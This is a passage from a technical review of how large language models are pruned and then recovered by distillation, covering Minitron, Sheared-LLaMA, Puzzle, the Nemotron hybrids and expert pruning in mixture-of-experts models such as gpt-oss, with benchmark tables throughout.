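| Next-token + forward divergence | 2.117 | 8.79 |
| Forward divergence alone | 2.107 | 8.72 |

These differences are small, with only about 3 percent in perplexity between the best and the worst. The choice mattered much more for a model with half its layers removed. For that model, reverse divergence alone gave a validation loss of 2.665 (a perplexity of 14.4), and forward divergence alone gave 2.155 (a perplexity of 8.6).

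The student predicted real text better when real text was left out of its loss. This is likely because soft targets give steadier corrections than single correct answers, as Hinton and colleagues found.

Newer results appear to weaken the case against the next-token loss. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut an 80-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, to 23 billion parameters. They then retrained it on 120 billion tokens with different losses. In the runs that included the next-token loss, its weight rose gradually from zero to a quarter. Adding it raised MMLU from 74.2 to 74.9 percent and the harder MMLU-Pro from 51.0 to 51.4. Tang and colleagues conclude that combining the next-token loss with distillation works better than distillation alone, particularly on tests of knowledge.

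Their results support this only weakly. On MMLU-Redux, which corrects errors in MMLU's questions, the score fell from 75.9 to 74.7, and GSM8K and a programming test each fell by more than a point. The average over all eight tests was 73.1 without the next-token loss and 72.9 with it. Leaving out the teacher made a bigger difference. A pruned model retrained with the next-token loss alone averaged 70.0, compared with 73.5 for their full recipe, which also trained the student to match the teacher's predictions several tokens ahead. Muralidharan and colleagues likewise found that distillation worked better than ordinary training, even at equal compute.

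There is still good reason to keep some real text in the loss. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that plain distillation can pass on the teacher's wrong answers, and that a student with much less capacity may be unable to follow the teacher closely.

A developer can also train the student to match the lists of numbers inside the teacher's layers. If the student has fewer channels, a learned matrix maps its lists to the teacher's width. In the Minitron tests, this matching helped only when many layers had been removed. For a model with 16 of its 32 layers removed, matching the token embeddings and one layer near the top of each model lowered the validation loss from 2.155 to 2.141. Pairing the wrong layers was worse than not matching at all, and the loss rose to 2.240 when Muralidharan and colleagues paired the student's top layer with one halfway up the teacher.

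The extra matching did not improve the width-pruned 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 58.0 percent on MMLU with it and 58.3 percent without it after retraining on 19 billion tokens. Sreenivas and colleagues later dropped the matching, even for the version of Llama with half its layers removed.

A developer who cuts a model in stages must also choose which model to use as the teacher. For the last stage of its 4-billion-parameter model, Nvidia could have used either the original 15-billion-parameter model or the 8-billion-parameter model it had just made, and the original worked better. Mistral also used its original model, and *Ministral 3* lists Mistral Small 3.1 as the teacher for all three sizes.

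### When the original data are private

Nvidia didn't have the training text for Meta's Llama 3.1 or Mistral's 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, so it had to retrain the pruned versions of both on its own dataset. Sreenivas and colleagues noticed that the original models were poor teachers on this unfamiliar text, and they suspect the cause is a difference in how often particular tokens occur. Because the loss compares the student's predictions only with the teacher's probabilities, and not with the actual text, it doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes.

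Nvidia's remedy, teacher correction, is to train the full-size teacher briefly on the new text before distilling from it. Each teacher was trained on about 100 billion tokens at a fifth of its original peak learning rate, so that it would adapt without changing much. Correction raised NeMo's score on MMLU from 69.0 to 70.1 percent and on the programming test MBPP from 42.6 to 47.9, but lowered it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 65.1 to 62.3.

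Sreenivas and colleagues retrained the pruned NeMo once with the original teacher and once with the corrected one. Correcting the teacher lowered the student's validation loss by more than 6 percent. If the loss was around 2, perplexity fell by about 11 percent, a much larger difference than the choice of loss function made on Nemotron-3 8B. However, they show this comparison only as loss curves, not as task scores, and a measure of how well the student predicts text favors a teacher fitted to Nvidia's text.

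They also tried pruning the original NeMo and distilling from a teacher that was still being corrected. The student did about as well as one with a fully corrected teacher. A developer can therefore correct the teacher while distilling from it, and can use the uncorrected model to decide what to prune.

Correcting the teacher took more compute than distilling one student from it, although the wide and shallow versions of the student could share one corrected teacher. By the rules of thumb for counting compute, training Llama 3.1 8B on 100 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. Distilling the 4.5-billion-parameter student on 94 billion tokens takes about 3.4 × 10²¹, including the teacher's share. Sreenivas and colleagues suggest that fewer tokens or a lighter form of fine-tuning might be enough, but leave that to later work. A developer that shrinks its own model can often avoid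 the problem. The Bielik team, for example, distilled from its original 11-billion-parameter model without correcting it, using its own Polish and English text.

The retraining text affects the student's abilities even when the student learns only from the teacher. The 8-billion-parameter model that Nvidia pruned from NeMo scored 58.5 percent on GSM8K and 36.2 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, while its corrected teacher scored 55.7 and 23.8 percent. Sreenivas and colleagues attribute the student's higher scores to the dataset.

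### Uneven recovery

Xia and colleagues retrained their pruned Llama 2 models without a teacher, partly because running one alongside the student takes a lot of compute. They used 50 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the first LLaMA's training data. RedPajama has seven domains: two collections of web pages (CommonCrawl and C4), GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers from arXiv, and the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

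They wanted to know how far the pruned model had recovered in each domain, which required an estimate of how well a model of that size ought to do. Meta had trained Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same number of tokens. For each domain, Xia and colleagues fitted a curve to the three losses:

loss = C + A / N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and C, A and α are fitted constants. Extending the curve down to 1.3 billion parameters gave the reference losses, such as 0.746 for GitHub and 2.125 for C4. Each reference loss is a baseline for a model of that size on a single domain. The baseline is rough because three models are just enough to determine three constants, leaving no data to check the fit. The target model is also far smaller than any of the three, and Xia and colleagues warn that such estimates may be biased.

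Sheared LLaMA reports that when the pruned 1.3-billion-parameter model was retrained on RedPajama's original mix, it ended up with a lower loss than the reference on GitHub and a much higher one on C4. The paper infers that pruning preserves more knowledge of small domains with predictable text than of large, varied ones.

An experiment with the first LLaMA allows a firmer comparison because Meta had also trained a model of the target size. Xia and colleagues cut LLaMA 13B to 7 billion parameters, retrained it on RedPajama, and compared its losses with those of Meta's LLaMA 7B.

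| Domain | LLaMA 13B (source) | LLaMA 7B (from scratch) | Derived 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl | 1.759 | 1.837 | 1.834 |
| C4 | 1.862 | 1.933 | 2.040 |
| Books | 1.950 | 2.032 | 2.098 |
| ArXiv papers | 1.386 | 1.434 | 1.446 |
| StackExchange | 1.421 | 1.511 | 1.454 |
| Wikipedia | 1.433 | 1.529 | 1.455 |
| GitHub | 0.667 | 0.711 | 0.633 |

The derived model's loss on Wikipedia is much closer to that of its 13-billion-parameter source than to that of the 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. But its loss on C4 and books is higher than that of the model trained from scratch. A derived model can therefore have more knowledge of one subject than its size predicts, and less of another. A single overall score would not show these differences, so someone worried about a particular subject has to test the model on it.

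Some of the advantage must come from the retraining itself, not just from knowledge that survived pruning, because the derived model beat even its source on GitHub. The retraining and test text both came from RedPajama, which would help the derived model in every domain. Its poor results on C4 and books are therefore more striking, and its good result on Wikipedia is somewhat less so.

For this experiment, Xia and colleagues left GitHub, StackExchange and ArXiv out of the pruning text, hoping that the domains would recover more evenly. Right after pruning, the model's loss on GitHub was 0.39 higher than LLaMA 7B's. After retraining on all seven domains, it was 0.08 lower than LLaMA 7B's. Leaving a subject out of the pruning text alone therefore does not remove it from the final model. Leaving it out of the retraining text as well may do more, since Xia and colleagues list poor recovery in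 uncovered domains as a limitation of their method. However, they retrained without a teacher. With distillation, the model could relearn some of the omitted subject from the teacher's probabilities, as the student model in Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment learned to recognize 3s even though its training data contained none.

### Dynamic batch loading

Xia and colleagues responded by giving more text to the domains that lagged behind. Every 400 steps, their program measures the loss in each domain and updates the domain's share of the training text:

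- gap = current loss − reference loss, or 0 if the model has already reached the reference
- new share = old share × exp(gap), rescaled so that all the shares add up to 1

Suppose the training text were a third C4, a third books and a third GitHub. With the derived 7B's losses as the current values and LLaMA 7B's as the reference, one update would give:

| Domain | Gap | exp(gap) | Old share | New share |
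|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.106 | 1.112 | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Books | 0.066 | 1.068 | 33.3% | 33.6% |
| GitHub | 0 | 1.000 | 33.3% | 31.4% |

Each update changes the shares only slightly, but the changes compound. If the gaps stayed the same for ten updates, the shares would be about 50, 33 and 17 percent. A full run has 128 updates, and in practice the shares settled after roughly 30 percent of the training.

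In the actual run for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, C4 supplied 49 percent of the text, up from 15 percent in RedPajama, while StackExchange's share fell from 2 percent to 1. The gaps between the model's losses and the reference losses became much more even, and the model did better on downstream tasks than one trained on the original mix. If a developer has released only one size, there are no sibling models for estimating reference losses, but the source model's own losses can be used instead. In the Sheared-LLaMA tests, this gave slightly worse results, especially in maths and programming.

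Setting the data mix by loss worked poorly for programming, because a good loss on code evidently didn't mean that the model could write it. The pruned 2.7-billion-parameter model already had a good loss on GitHub text, so the method gave it only 0.4 billion tokens from that domain. That was 0.8 percent of the total, compared with 4.5 percent in RedPajama. The model solved 4.9 percent of the problems on HumanEval, while Llama 2 7B solved 12.8 percent. Some of that gap is due to its smaller size, but OpenLLaMA 3B v2, a model of about the same size trained from scratch on more code, solved 10.4 percent.

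### From base model to assistant

After retraining, the pruned model is usually still a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Nvidia pruned the base version of Llama 3.1, so its models inherited none of Meta's instruction and safety training, which exists only in a separate set of weights. Anyone who wants an assistant has to do that training again.

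Sreenivas and colleagues fine-tuned their models first on maths and code, then on instructions, and finished with two rounds of preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. The width-pruned Llama then scored 79.5 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, close to the 80.4 of Meta's own 8-billion-parameter assistant. It was better at calling software functions (55.0 against 44.3) but far behind on HumanEval, a programming test (47.0 against 72.6), and MMLU, a knowledge test (59.9 against 69.4). The ability to follow instructions and call functions seems much easier to restore than knowledge or programming skill.

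The amount of post-training varies widely. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of instructions and responses, enough to show that their models made better assistants than others of similar size. The Bielik team trained on about 20 million instructions and dialogues, then on 114,000 preference samples, and finally applied reinforcement learning on 143,000 tasks. Its 7.35-billion-parameter assistant kept about 90 percent of the original model's overall score. Recovery was again uneven, ranging from 94.7 percent on a general Polish leaderboard to 80.8 percent in machine translation.

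These projects give much less evidence about safety training. None of the eight tests that Sreenivas and colleagues ran on their assistants measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* reports that preference training made harmful output much less likely, but none of the nine tests in its summary of results measures harmful output. The method doesn't require safety training, and a developer who wants a model without refusals can stop at the base model.

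The alternative is to prune a model that already has its instruction and safety training. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that this may work if the developer retrains on part of the same alignment data, but they had not tried it, and their evidence comes from an earlier stage of training. Nvidia had trained Nemotron-4 15B first on web text and then on cleaner text. Pruning the finished model and retraining it on the cleaner text gave 61.9 percent on MMLU. Pruning it after the web phase and retraining it on both kinds of text gave 54.7 percent, despite using more tokens. Pruning late in training therefore seems better than pruning early, but extending that result to alignment training is a guess.

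Jiang and colleagues started from models already trained as assistants. Removing a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Instruct lowered its score on IFBench, another test of following instructions, from 34.3 to 29.7, and retraining did not raise it. Its AIME score fell from 54 percent to 8.5 percent, and retraining brought it back to 32 percent. Salim and colleagues had seen the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B, where instruction following failed first. How well instruction following survives therefore probably depends on the model, the parts removed and the test. Whether a pruned model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse has to be tested separately.

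### Low loss and failed answers

A retrained model with a good loss may still be unable to complete a task, as the maths scores of Nvidia's depth-pruned Llama showed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* suggests that strong results may also require carefully chosen data and several stages of alignment training.

Jiang and colleagues ran the original and the pruned Qwen3-8B on solutions written by the original, measured the forward divergence at every token, and sorted the tokens into five equal groups by divergence. The worst fifth accounted for about 82 percent of the total. In that group, the average divergence fell from 2.11 after pruning to 0.63 after retraining, while the next-worst group finished at 0.21. Most of the student's predictions were therefore close to the teacher's, but a minority remained far off, and one of those can be enough to ruin a long solution.

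Another difficulty is that ordinary distillation uses text the student did not generate, so the student is not trained to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate an answer and then training it on the teacher's probabilities at each step. Jiang and colleagues applied it after first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's solutions. It raised the AIME score from 37 to 42 percent, but the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 45.5 to 42.4.

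The loss can mislead here as well. Once an answer has begun to repeat itself, teacher and student may both predict more repetition, so the divergence between them is low even though the answer is useless. Jiang and colleagues found that many answers still ran to the length limit after on-policy distillation, a failure that can be detected by counting unfinished answers.

The choice of what to cut also mattered more in these tests than it did for models retrained at length on general text. The retrained model reached 14 percent on AIME when neurons were chosen by Minitron's score and 42 percent when they were chosen by Wanda's. Jiang and colleagues raised that to 48.5 percent by scoring neurons with extra weight on the tokens where a trial cut had hurt the model's performance most.

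*ShortOPD* (2026) uses the warning signs to adjust the limit on answer length during training. It starts the student with a low limit and checks the answers for repetition. It lowers the limit when many answers end in loops and raises it when they stay coherent but are cut off.

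## Adapting the procedure to very large, hybrid and mixture-of-experts models

Most of the source models described so far are ordinary transformers with 15 billion parameters or fewer. Nvidia has also cut Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion parameters. At that scale, the Minitron search for a good shape needs a great deal of compute, because retraining each trial candidate would take about 30 times as much as it did for an 8-billion-parameter one. Newer source models also contain parts, such as Mamba layers and experts, that Minitron's original scores don't cover.

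### A cheaper replacement for each layer

In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) avoided testing whole models by preparing more efficient versions of each layer and evaluating them one at a time. Their main example is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. A layer's attention can keep its 8 key and value heads, drop to 4, 2 or 1, be replaced by a single matrix, or be removed. Its feed-forward block can keep its full width, take one of six smaller widths, be replaced by a single matrix, or be removed. Each of the 80 layers therefore has 6 × 9 = 54 possible combinations, which gives about 10¹³⁸ possible models.

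The replacements start from the source model's own weights. A narrower feed-forward block, for instance, keeps the neurons that contribute most to the block's output. Each replacement then learns to copy the original layer's output from the same input, with the loss

loss = MSE(original output, replacement output) / MSE(original output, 0)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A perfect copy scores 0, and a replacement that outputs only zeros scores 1. The inputs always come from the intact source model, so all the replacements can train at the same time. Attention and feed-forward replacements train separately, which leaves 11 to train in each layer, or 880 in all. This stage uses about 1 billion tokens.

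To measure the damage from a replacement, Bercovich and colleagues put it into the otherwise intact model and compute how far the output probabilities diverge from the original ones. They estimate the damage to a whole model by adding up the figures for its layers. They also time each replacement on the actual GPU and record its memory use. A standard optimisation program then picks one version of every layer so that the total damage is as small as possible, subject to limits such as

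- memory for weights + b × memory for one text's cache ≤ GPU memory
- b × text length / total running time ≥ required tokens per second

where b is the number of texts the model handles at once. The cache holds the keys and values that attention has computed for earlier tokens. The program finds a good solution within seconds. It has no target for the number of parameters, which simply follows from the hardware limits.

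Adding up the damage from each layer only roughly approximates the damage from changing the layers together. Sreenivas and colleagues found that the 16 layers with the lowest individual scores were a bad set to remove together. This problem affects Puzzle less because most of its replacements still do some of the original layer's work. When Bercovich and colleagues allowed only removals, the model scored 75.4 percent on MMLU before any training of the whole network, compared with 78.4 percent with the full set of options.

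The last step is ordinary distillation of the whole model on 45 billion tokens. The student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities and the direction of its hidden-state vector at every layer. Matching hidden states had not helped the width-pruned Minitron model, but in a 5-billion-token test it raised Puzzle's combined score from 83.1 to 84.2. The gain came mostly from MT-Bench, a conversation test, while MMLU rose by only 0.3 points.

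The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, keeps the middle layers (16 to 42) at full capacity and reduces computation in the earlier and later layers.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Nemotron-51B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| HumanEval | 75.9 | 73.8 |
| Summarisation (XLSum) | 33.9 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.93 | 8.99 |

In one text-generation setting, the smaller model produced 6,472 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 2,975 for the original. It was pruned from Meta's finished assistant rather than the base model that Nvidia had used for Minitron, so the MT-Bench score is some evidence that assistant behaviour can survive pruning. None of the 11 benchmarks in the comparison tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

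After only 3.7 billion tokens of distillation, Nemotron-51B regained 98.8 percent of its source model's score on MMLU and MT-Bench. But Puzzle removed only about 27 percent of the parameters, compared with 44 percent in Nvidia's Llama 3.1 8B models, so there was less lost performance to recover.

One of the Puzzle experiments is relevant to whether a developer can keep a subject out of a derived model. Bercovich and colleagues built a model using only Project Gutenberg books, mostly literary works, for training, pruning and scoring. It scored 64.5 percent on the science and technology part of MMLU, compared with 70.4 percent for a model built with a broad mixture of text. The model therefore kept most of the scientific knowledge without scientific text, presumably in the copied weights. Neither model went through the final distillation, and a long run on novels alone might have eroded more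 of that knowledge.

A developer can also choose layers to favour a particular subject. Bercovich and colleagues scored replacement layers for Llama 3.1 8B by their effect on half of the MMLU subjects. The resulting model scored higher on the other half than one chosen by general divergence (66.2 against 64.9 percent) but lower on MT-Bench (7.57 against 8.06).

Once the library of replacements exists, developers can use it to build models for many different machines. A nested model goes further by holding several sizes in one set of weights. Its developer orders the neurons and other parts by importance and trains the model at several cut-off points together, so that keeping only the first part of each matrix gives a working smaller model. Releasing the largest size therefore also releases all the smaller ones, which need no retraining.

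### The Llama-Nemotron models

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes the clearest cases of a company deriving a product line from another company's largest release. Nvidia used Puzzle to cut Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to the 49-billion-parameter Super, and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct to the 253-billion-parameter Ultra. Of the replacements Puzzle offers, removing attention and narrowing the feed-forward blocks saved the most time and memory.

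Super had to run on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It was distilled on 40 billion tokens to recover lost quality. With its reasoning mode switched off, it scored 50.0 percent on the science test GPQA-Diamond and 74.0 percent on the maths test MATH500, compared with 50.5 and 73.8 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

Ultra had to fit on eight H100s. In some places, Puzzle had removed the attention from several layers in a row, leaving their feed-forward blocks next to each other. Nvidia merged these into fewer, wider blocks that can run in parallel. This step, called FFN Fusion, brought the total reduction in response time to a factor of 1.71. Ultra then went through 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion tokens of ordinary training on Nvidia's own data.

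| Test | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Ultra 253B after this training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| MATH500 | 69.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| Long texts (RULER, 128,000 tokens) | 73.7 | 83.2 |

Ultra has 38 percent fewer parameters than its source but scored only half a point lower on MMLU. Its gain of almost 11 points in maths can't have come from pruning and is probably due to the extra training. Bercovich and colleagues report that the pruned model, before FFN Fusion and that training, kept 99.5 percent of its source's average score on five tests.

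Ultra's later training makes it harder to tell which abilities it inherited from Llama. Nvidia fine-tuned it on 33 million synthetic examples, many with reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and then used about 140,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. With reasoning switched on, the finished model scored 76.0 percent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 43.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 71.5 for DeepSeek-R1. Its abilities come from Meta's weights, Nvidia's text and DeepSeek's answers, and testing the finished model can't separate their contributions. Nvidia also published the checkpoint from before the reasoning training, which provides better evidence of what Ultra inherited from Llama.

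### Hybrid models and MiniPuzzle

Attention becomes expensive in long texts because its cache grows with every token. A Mamba layer instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token:

h_t = A_t × h_(t−1) + B_t × x_t

y_t = C_t × h_t + D × x_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t determines how much of the old state is kept, B_t determines what enters the state, and C_t determines what the layer reads out of it. D passes some of the input directly to the output. Hybrid models replace most attention layers with Mamba layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-H 56B has 54 Mamba layers, 54 feed-forward layers and 10 attention layers.

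*Nemotron-H* describes how Nvidia cut this model to 47 billion parameters with a simplified method called MiniPuzzle. Nvidia wanted the smaller model to process a million tokens of text on a consumer GPU with 32 GiB of memory (one GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). Even at 4-bit precision, the original model's weights alone would take 29.5 GiB.

MiniPuzzle removes each layer in turn and measures how much the network's final outputs change. It scores feed-forward neurons as Minitron does. It then tries combinations of layer count and feed-forward width, using the same width in every layer, and keeps the roughly 400 that fit in memory. Nvidia ran these candidates on a million tokens, checking how often each predicted the right next token and how often it agreed with the original model's first choice. This reduced the list to 130, and benchmark tests reduced it to three. Nvidia then distilled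 each of the three on about 7 billion tokens. In the table, the arrows run from the score just after pruning to the score after distillation.

| Test | Source 56B | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.2 | 81.5 → 83.7 | 80.8 → 83.2 | 81.3 → 83.6 |
| GSM8K | 91.4 | 67.9 → 89.2 | 60.7 → 91.1 | 19.5 → 90.5 |
| Programming | 67.0 | 52.0 → 64.9 | 52.7 → 64.6 | 23.0 → 64.9 |
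| Average | 70.6 | 63.3 → 69.3 | 62.1 → 69.6 | 53.7 → 69.5 |

After pruning, Candidate 3 scored only 19.5 percent on GSM8K but 81.3 on MMLU. It had kept most of its factual knowledge but lost most of its ability to work through a problem. A short distillation run restored that ability.

Nvidia chose candidate 2 and distilled it on 63 billion tokens. The final model has 44 Mamba, 49 feed-forward and 5 attention layers. It scored 83.6 on MMLU, against 84.2 for the original, and 57.4 on the maths test MATH, against 59.4. Pruning removed only about 16 percent of the original model, and the final model runs 1.2 times as fast.

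### Removing parts of a Mamba layer

The order of neurons in a feed-forward block doesn't matter, so a developer can sort them by score and remove the lowest-scoring ones. Doing the same to the heads of a Mamba layer would break the layer. Each Mamba layer in Nemotron-H 8B has 128 heads in 8 groups of 16, and the heads in a group share the same B and C values. Sorting all 128 heads together would move some of them into another group, where they would receive the wrong values.

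*Efficient Hybrid Language Model Compression through Group-Aware SSM Pruning* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas et al., 2025) therefore ranks heads only within their own group and keeps the same number from each. Going from 128 heads to 112, for example, means removing two from every group. Each head also has 64 channels, and a channel removed from one head must be removed from all of them. The method scores the channels first, then ranks the heads using only the channels that will remain.

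They used this method, together with ordinary width pruning, to cut Nemotron-H 8B to 4 billion parameters. From more than a hundred shapes that met the size limit, they chose the 22 with the lowest loss before retraining, distilled each on 3.8 billion tokens, and then distilled the best one on about 380 billion. In a separate experiment, they removed between 4 and 26 of the 52 layers and distilled the results on 126 billion tokens. Scores on tests of core knowledge hardly changed, while maths and programming scores fell significantly. The depth-pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B had shown much the same pattern.

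Removing Mamba heads seems worthwhile only for deep cuts. Nvidia found that it severely reduced accuracy in the 56-billion-parameter model, and MiniPuzzle does not remove any. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) compares two models with the same number of layers and channels and almost the same size. After a short distillation, the model with all 128 Mamba heads and narrower feed-forward blocks averaged 63.0 percent on reasoning tests, while the one with 112 heads and wider blocks averaged 59.1 percent.

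### Nemotron Nano 2 and the memory of one GPU

Nemotron Nano 2 began as a 12-billion-parameter hybrid that Nvidia had trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia wanted a version that could handle 128,000 tokens of text on one A10G, a GPU with 22 GiB of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the original weights alone take up 22.9 GiB, so they don't fit. After setting aside 5 percent for software and 1.3 GiB for a component that processes images, Nvidia had 19.66 GiB left.

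The pruned model's 8.89 billion parameters take up 16.6 GiB. Its four attention layers each have 8 key and 8 value heads that are 128 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, each token adds 4 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 16,384 bytes to the cache, so 128,000 tokens take up about 2 GiB and the total is within the limit. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention layers with heads of the same size, so its cache would need about 16 GiB for the same text.

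Nvidia chose the depth first. After 6 billion tokens of distillation, versions with 52, 54 and 56 layers averaged 44.9, 47.4 and 51.5 percent on reasoning tests, so it kept 56 of the original 62 layers. It then narrowed the model, cutting channels from 5,120 to 4,480 and feed-forward neurons per layer from 20,480 to 15,680.

From here Nvidia made two models, a base model and a reasoning model. The base model was distilled on roughly 480 billion tokens: about 120 billion after the depth cut, 360 billion after the width cut, and 2.5 billion more with very long texts. The reasoning model, pruned from the aligned version of the original, was distilled on only about 136 billion tokens, plus several rounds of reinforcement learning and preference training.

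| Test | 12B base | 9B base | Qwen3-8B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 78.2 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.0 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| MMLU in eight other languages | 75.1 | 69.9 | 72.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.7 | 91.4 | 84.0 |
| MATH | 83.5 | 80.5 | 55.4 |

Here the procedure preserved school-level maths better than knowledge. The 9-billion-parameter model lost almost 4 points on MMLU and 5 on the versions in other languages, and it did worse on both than the smaller Qwen3-8B. Nvidia got these results even though it had the original training data and used far more tokens than it did for Llama. So a derived model doesn't automatically have more knowledge than other models of its size, although Qwen3-8B is an imperfect baseline for size because its training data was also different.

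### Why reasoning models need reasoning data

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought in which it tries approaches, checks them and sometimes starts again. Ordinary web text contains little of this, so a student distilled only on web pages gets little practice at continuing a half-finished solution. If web text is also used to choose what to prune, neurons that are active mainly during long solutions may look unimportant.

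For the reasoning version of Nemotron Nano 2, Nvidia compared three mixtures of reasoning examples and ordinary pretraining text. After about 6 billion tokens, average maths accuracy was 57.5 percent with 50 percent reasoning data, 58.5 percent with 70 percent reasoning data and 57.2 percent with 90 percent reasoning data. These differences are small, and Nvidia doesn't report a version without reasoning data, so the test helps to set the proportion but doesn't show how much the reasoning data matter. For the base model, Nvidia used only pretraining data.

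Pruning can make a model's answers longer as well as less accurate, and both problems need correcting. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models* (Jing, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pruned model adds unnecessary steps on problems it can still solve and keeps generating without reaching an answer on problems it can no longer solve. It may therefore take longer than the original model to answer, even though it generates each token faster.

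Their own method compares a short and a long correct solution to the same problem and preferentially removes neurons that are more active in the long one. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning, removing 20 percent of the parameters in its layers. They then trained the pruned model further to shorten its answers. On four maths tests, it used 8 to 22 percent fewer thinking tokens than a model pruned with a standard score and given the same training, and its accuracy was within half a point.

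Reinforcement learning after pruning can also make a model worse at some tasks. In Nemotron Nano 2, it improved instruction following but lowered the score on MMLU-Pro. A further 0.4 billion tokens of distillation reversed that loss.

### Removing and merging experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router picks a few experts and gives each a weight, or gate. The layer's output is

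y(x) = Σ g_j(x) × E_j(x), summed over the chosen experts j

where E_j is the output of expert j and g_j is its gate. Total parameters count every expert, and active parameters count only those that process a given token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. As *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) points out, all the experts have to be in memory even though most of them are idle at any moment. Some models now combine experts with Mamba layers, as in Nvidia's own later family, described in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025).

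Removing experts reduces the total number of parameters, which is the main factor in how many facts a model can store. The number of active parameters stays the same as long as the router still picks the same number of experts, so removing experts mainly saves memory, with little or no reduction in the computation per token.

One scoring method, REAP, takes the tokens for which the router chose an expert and averages the size of that expert's contribution:

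score of expert j = average of [ g_j(x) × ‖E_j(x)‖ ] over the tokens sent to expert j

The developer deletes the experts with the lowest scores, and the router selects from the rest. Merging instead keeps some experts as centres and combines each with other experts that behave similarly. REAM, a version of merging that *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares with REAP, assigns experts to the most important centres first and keeps only the centres' router entries.

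Merging takes away some of the router's control, although it doesn't discard any expert entirely. Suppose the router gives two experts gates of 0.7 and 0.3 for one token, and 0.2 and 0.8 for another. Once the experts are merged, both tokens get the same fixed blend. *REAP the Experts* (2025) argues for pruning mainly because it lets the router control each surviving expert separately. That argument concerns compression without retraining. Long distillation might narrow the gap between pruning and merging, as it did between scoring methods for ordinary transformers.

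### Models cut from gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, in 2025. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) cut it to 88 billion parameters. Puzzle could keep 8, 16, 32, 64, 96 or all 128 of the experts in each layer. It removed a quarter of the experts overall, mostly from the later layers.

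They also limited 8 of the 18 attention layers that covered the whole text to the latest 8,192 tokens. Puzzle's usual damage score measures the effect of this change poorly because predicting the next word seldom depends on distant text, so they scored these replacements with a test of reasoning over long documents.

To rank the experts in a layer, Bercovich and colleagues removed one at a time and measured the average change in the layer's output over all tokens. This can give a different ranking from REAP's. Suppose the router sends 10 percent of tokens to expert A and 0.1 percent to expert B, and their contributions have average sizes of 0.6 and 2. REAP compares these sizes and ranks B higher. The average squared change over all tokens is roughly 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036 for A and 0.001 × 2² = 0.004 for B, so Bercovich and colleagues' method would remove B first. A rarely used specialist is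 therefore more likely to survive under REAP. This could matter for hazardous knowledge if it sits in a few specialised experts, though it may well be spread across many.

After pruning, the model was distilled on 84 billion tokens and then trained with reinforcement learning, with the experts and the router frozen in both stages. Removing a quarter of the experts shrank the whole model by about a quarter, so nearly all of its parameters must be in the experts. Most of the derived model's weights are therefore exact copies of OpenAI's, and the surviving experts retain whatever knowledge they held.

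On eight H100s, the new model generates 1.63 times as many tokens per second as the original with long texts and 1.22 times as many with short ones. Its average accuracy was 100.8 percent of the original's at the highest reasoning setting and 108.2 percent at the lowest. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for some of this accuracy, so removing the experts may still have done harm. Multiverse Computing's HyperNova-60B is another smaller model derived from the same original.

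### Whose weights they were

Only some of these models were made under the conditions an outsider faces, with the published weights but not the original training data.

| Derived model | Source model | Source developer | Parameters removed | Retraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-51B | Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 27% | 45B |
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 30% | 40B |
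| Llama-Nemotron Ultra 253B | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 38% | 153B |
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B | gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | about 25% | 84B |
| Nemotron-H 47B | Nemotron-H 56B | Nvidia | 16% | 63B |
| Nemotron-H 4B | Nemotron-H 8B | Nvidia | 50% | 380B |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B (base) | Nemotron Nano 2 12B | Nvidia | 25% | 480B |

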